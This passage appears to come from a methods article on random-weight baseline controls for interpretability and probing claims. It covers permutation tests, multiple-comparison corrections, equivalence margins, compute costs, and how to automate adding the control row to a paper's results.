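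4. Calculate *p* = (1 + count) / (*B* + 1).

Suppose the restaurant-review group draws 20 untrained encoders and the trained encoder outscores them all. Then *p* = 1/21, or 0.048. If training made no difference to the score, the trained encoder would be one more draw, and each of the 21 encoders would be equally likely to score highest. If one untrained encoder matched the trained one, *p* would be 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 draws, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or 0.0099, and *p* stays below 0.05 even if four untrained encoders outscore the trained one.

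The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. Without it, *p* would be zero whenever the trained network ranked first, even though 20 draws can't rule out chance completely.

With five draws, *p* cannot fall below 1/6, or 0.17. In the earlier review example, the trained encoder's 84% was seven standard deviations above the mean of five untrained encoders, but it could not be significant under this test. The test is also one-sided, so it cannot detect training that lowers a score. A two-sided version doubles *p*, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 39 draws.

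A random network tested against 20 other random networks will come first about once in 21 tries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore goes too far in stating that no false discoveries of this kind can remain if the comparison networks are fully random.

Fewer random networks are enough if a group has trained its own network several times. *PISCES* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual conditions in the solar wind, compares 11 trained runs with four untrained ones. The researchers calculated the difference between the group means for each of the 1,365 ways to label four of the 15 runs "untrained", and counted how often it was at least as large as the real difference. The lowest *p* this test can give is 1/1,365, or 0.0007, compared with 0.2 for four untrained networks and a single trained run. The untrained runs had the higher mean in one comparison (*p* = 0.054), while every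 trained run scored above the untrained mean in another (*p* = 0.004).

### Large against chance, small against random networks

Méloux's group first showed that a standard analysis can easily produce positive results on a random network. They passed 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main components of each layer correlated with sentiment. Several correlations had *p* < 0.05, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

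The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, and they expect that a correction would remove these findings. The probe probably succeeds for a different reason, since random layers preserve information about which words a sentence contains.

They then applied their test to three probing tasks, including the sentiment task described earlier, with 100 random networks for each.

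| Task | Trained network against guessing | Trained network against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | Large effects at every layer | No layer significant |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers significant, with much smaller effects |
| Coordinates of places, Pythia-160M | Large effects | Final layers significant |

For sentiment, the difference between the trained and random networks grew in the later layers but never became significant. The probes used 1,000 sentences, so a larger test might have detected a gain.

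The random networks in the places task kept the trained word vectors. These vectors alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered *R*² to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, although the paper calls the improvement in *R*² slight. When random networks barely differ from one another, even a small gain can equal many standard deviations, so researchers should also report the gain in the original units.

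Testing every layer separately requires more random networks. A Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042 for BERT's 12 layers. The smallest possible *p* from 100 draws is 0.0099, so no layer could pass, however high its score. Reaching the corrected threshold takes at least 239 draws. Comparing the trained network's highest layer score with the highest from each random network requires fewer draws, because it is only one test. It also accounts for the choice of layer.

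### Intervals for the training gain

A *p*-value doesn't measure how large the training gain is, so researchers should report the gain with an interval that accounts for variation in both the random weights and the test examples.

In the review example, the five untrained encoders scored 78% to 80%, and the gain was 5 points. The spread between them gives a 95% interval of 4.1 to 5.9 points. But suppose the group tested the encoders on only 1,000 reviews. On 100 of these, only the probe on the trained encoder was right, and on 50, only the probe on a typical untrained encoder was right. The standard error of the gain is then

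√(100 + 50 − 50²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.012

or 1.2 points, which gives an interval of 2.6 to 7.4. In this case, the choice of reviews matters more than the choice of random weights.

This paired calculation compares the two encoders on the same reviews, which removes the variation that comes from some reviews being hard for both. If the group had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of reviews, the interval would have been 1.6 to 8.4.

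Researchers should also state what changes between seeds. For some of Jeon and colleagues' datasets, each seed split the patients differently into fitting and test groups. For others the split was fixed, so a probe on the frozen pretrained network gave the same score for all five seeds. Those identical scores do not show how much the result would vary with other patients.

Using a single seed can reverse the sign of a result. For one model on one dataset, the fine-tuning gain was −0.060 with one seed but averaged 0.059 over five seeds.

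### Comparing many datasets and models

If a claim is about a type of task rather than one dataset, the datasets should be the units of comparison. For each time-series model, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim averaged the results into one pretrained and one untrained score per dataset, then used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare them. The test ranks the datasets by the size of the difference between the two scores, then compares the total rank of the datasets where the pretrained model did better with the total rank of those where it did worse.

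Five pairs are too few for this test. There are 32 possible patterns of gains and losses, so even five gains out of five give a two-sided *p* of 2/32, or 0.0625.

Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim had enough datasets, but they tested seven models. If pretraining had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 30% chance of at least one *p* below 0.05. The Holm correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest *p* by seven, the next by six, and so on. It then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match.

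| Model | Median gain in points | *p* | Multiplied by | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuTime | 4.2 | below 0.001 | 7 | 0.002 |
| MOMENT-Small | 2.4 | 0.011 | 6 | 0.066 |
| UniTS | 0.4 | 0.021 | 5 | 0.107 |
| Mantis | 2.6 | 0.053 | 4 | 0.210 |
| MOMENT-Large | 2.35 | 0.075 | 3 | 0.225 |
| MantisV2 | 0.8 | 0.116 | 2 | 0.233 |
| MOMENT-Base | 1.2 | 0.143 | 1 | 0.233 |

The Wilcoxon test and the interval for the mean gain can lead to different conclusions. MOMENT-Small had a *p* of 0.011 before correction, but its interval included zero. MantisV2 had a *p* of 0.116, but its interval excluded zero. A few very large gains or losses can shift the mean substantially, while the Wilcoxon test uses only their ranks. MantisV2's mean gain was 2.6 points, more than three times its median, so a minority of datasets account for much of it. Researchers should decide in advance which analysis their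 conclusion will depend on.

The intervals for the mean gain were 3 to 7 points wide, mostly because of differences between datasets. The untrained scores, averaged over datasets and classifiers, varied by only 0.2 to 0.5 points between seeds, so using more seeds would hardly have narrowed the intervals.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is a less strict alternative for studies that make many comparisons. It limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, rather than the chance of any false finding. Jeon and colleagues measured 30 fine-tuning gains and losses. Nine had 95% intervals that excluded zero, and five of those remained significant after this correction.

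### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A non-significant difference may mean only that the study was too small. To support a claim that training made no practical difference, researchers should choose the smallest gain that would matter and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

Suppose the review group decides that a gain or loss of less than 2 points is unimportant. An interval of −0.6 to 1.6 would support calling the encoders equivalent for this task, while an interval of −3 to 4 would leave the question open. By this standard, none of the seven time-series models can be called equivalent to its untrained copies. Every interval extends beyond even a 3-point margin.

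### What the control costs

A forward pass, in which a network processes an input without changing its weights, takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with 7 billion weights and 1 million tokens of test data, this comes to

2 × 7 billion × 1 million = 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations

Training takes about six operations per weight and token, because working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Pretraining the same model on 300 billion tokens therefore takes

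6 × 7 billion × 300 billion = 1.3 × 10²² operations

The forward pass for one random copy takes about 1/900,000 of the computation used for pretraining, and 20 copies take about 1/45,000. These figures exclude some of the attention computation, which would add to both the forward passes and pretraining.

The table converts these figures into time on one A100, a common data-centre chip, running at 40% of its maximum speed. The sparse autoencoder row gives the time Korznikov and colleagues reported for each autoencoder they trained on 500 million tokens, using one smaller language model and one of about the same size.

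| Job | One random network | 20 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, 1 million tokens | 2 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Fine-tuning, three passes through 1 million tokens | 17 minutes | 6 hours |
| Fitting an SAE | 12 hours | 240 hours |
| Pretraining, for comparison | 28,000 hours | |

A probing control also requires fitting a new classifier for each random network. With small encoders, fitting the classifiers may take longer than the forward passes. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim's 183 comparisons required 3,660 tuned classifiers for the random networks and 732 for the pretrained ones.

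Zare ran the controls for EEG models on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. On Korean recordings from people with and without dementia, a random copy of REVE scored 0.667 and the pretrained model scored 0.570, where 0.5 is chance. *Reason to Play* ran the control on much larger models, using random copies of language models with 9, 27 and 35 billion weights. The trained models predicted brain activity 6.4 to 6.9 times as well as the random copies. An earlier study using the same brain scans had not included this control.

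SAEs take more compute because researchers must fit a new one to each random model. Fitting twenty for a single layer would take ten days on one chip. A group with enough compute for only two or three should report each result separately and avoid claiming significance from this test. Some other controls need no new SAE or training run. Shuffling labels or rotating activations, for example, can reuse saved activations, but these controls test different claims.

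Evaluating fine-tuning requires a from-scratch baseline, and the number of training runs multiplies quickly. In their main comparison, Jeon and colleagues tested 30 pairs of model and dataset from two starting points with five seeds each, which took 300 training runs of up to 50 passes through the data. In a smaller test, choosing the learning rate separately for each pretrained model would have raised its score by 0.031 on average, so a fair comparison may need even more runs.

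### Adding the row automatically

If a paper's code is available, a script could add the random-weight row to its results:

1. Find the line that loads the trained model, and replace it with one that builds the same model from its configuration file. This file lists the number and size of the layers but contains no weights. In Hugging Face's software, `from_config` does this, while `from_pretrained` loads trained weights.
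2. Check that the weights are random.
3. Run the rest of the evaluation unchanged, including the fitting of the probe and the choice of its settings.
4. Repeat with other seeds, and report the mean, the spread, the training gain and the number of draws.

The second step matters because a script that accidentally loaded the trained weights would produce a perfect tie between the trained network and the control. A quick check for a language model is to measure its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct next token. A model that gave all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens equal probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8. An untrained GPT-2 has a loss of about 11.0, because its random outputs are slightly uneven, and a trained one has a loss of a little over 3 on web text. An untrained ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes should have a loss of about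 ln 1,000, or 6.9.

A loss near 10.8 doesn't prove that every weight is random. Resetting only a separate output layer would raise the loss to about the same level while leaving all the layers below trained, so the script should also compare each weight matrix with the trained version.

The script also needs a way to identify which claims require the control. An AI reviewer could sort the paper's claims into those about decodability, transfer and explanations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a similar tool for circuits. The tool prompts a language model to check whether a written explanation includes evidence for each item on a list of guidelines. An item for random-weight baselines would be easy to add, but this kind of tool checks the text without running the experiment.

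Sorting claims is difficult even for people. In *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), two people classified how strongly the abstracts of 30 interpretability papers claimed to have found causes, and agreed on 80% of them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used an AI model to assess whether claims went beyond the evidence from the methods used. The model gave lower confidence ratings for probing and SAE claims than for claims based on interventions. Annotators' confidence ratings barely agreed with each other, so low confidence is not a reliable way to choose which claims a person should check.

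An AI reviewer would therefore be most useful for suggesting where a baseline is missing, with a researcher deciding whether the claim needs one.

### How often papers include the control

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many papers that make claims about learned representations include a random-weight baseline. The closest figure covers only explanations of individual models. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviews 361 papers from 2014 to 2020 and lists five (1.4%) that used the parameter randomization test. That figure understates how readily researchers adopted the test, because the test was new in 2018 and does not apply to every kind of explanation in the review. The review recommends randomizing the weights several times, in case one random network happens to give an explanation similar to the trained network's.

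Lin and Liu also examined ten well-known interpretability papers in more detail and found that none included a test that, by their criteria, could prove its causal claim wrong. This doesn't mean that all ten lacked random-weight controls, since one of them, *Towards Monosemanticity*, compared its SAE features with those from a random model. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so their results don't estimate how common a practice is in the field.

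Jeon and colleagues tested five public EEG models and state that most of the reports introducing them lack an untrained copy of the encoder, a band-power baseline and a layer chosen on validation data. They do not give a separate count for each control.
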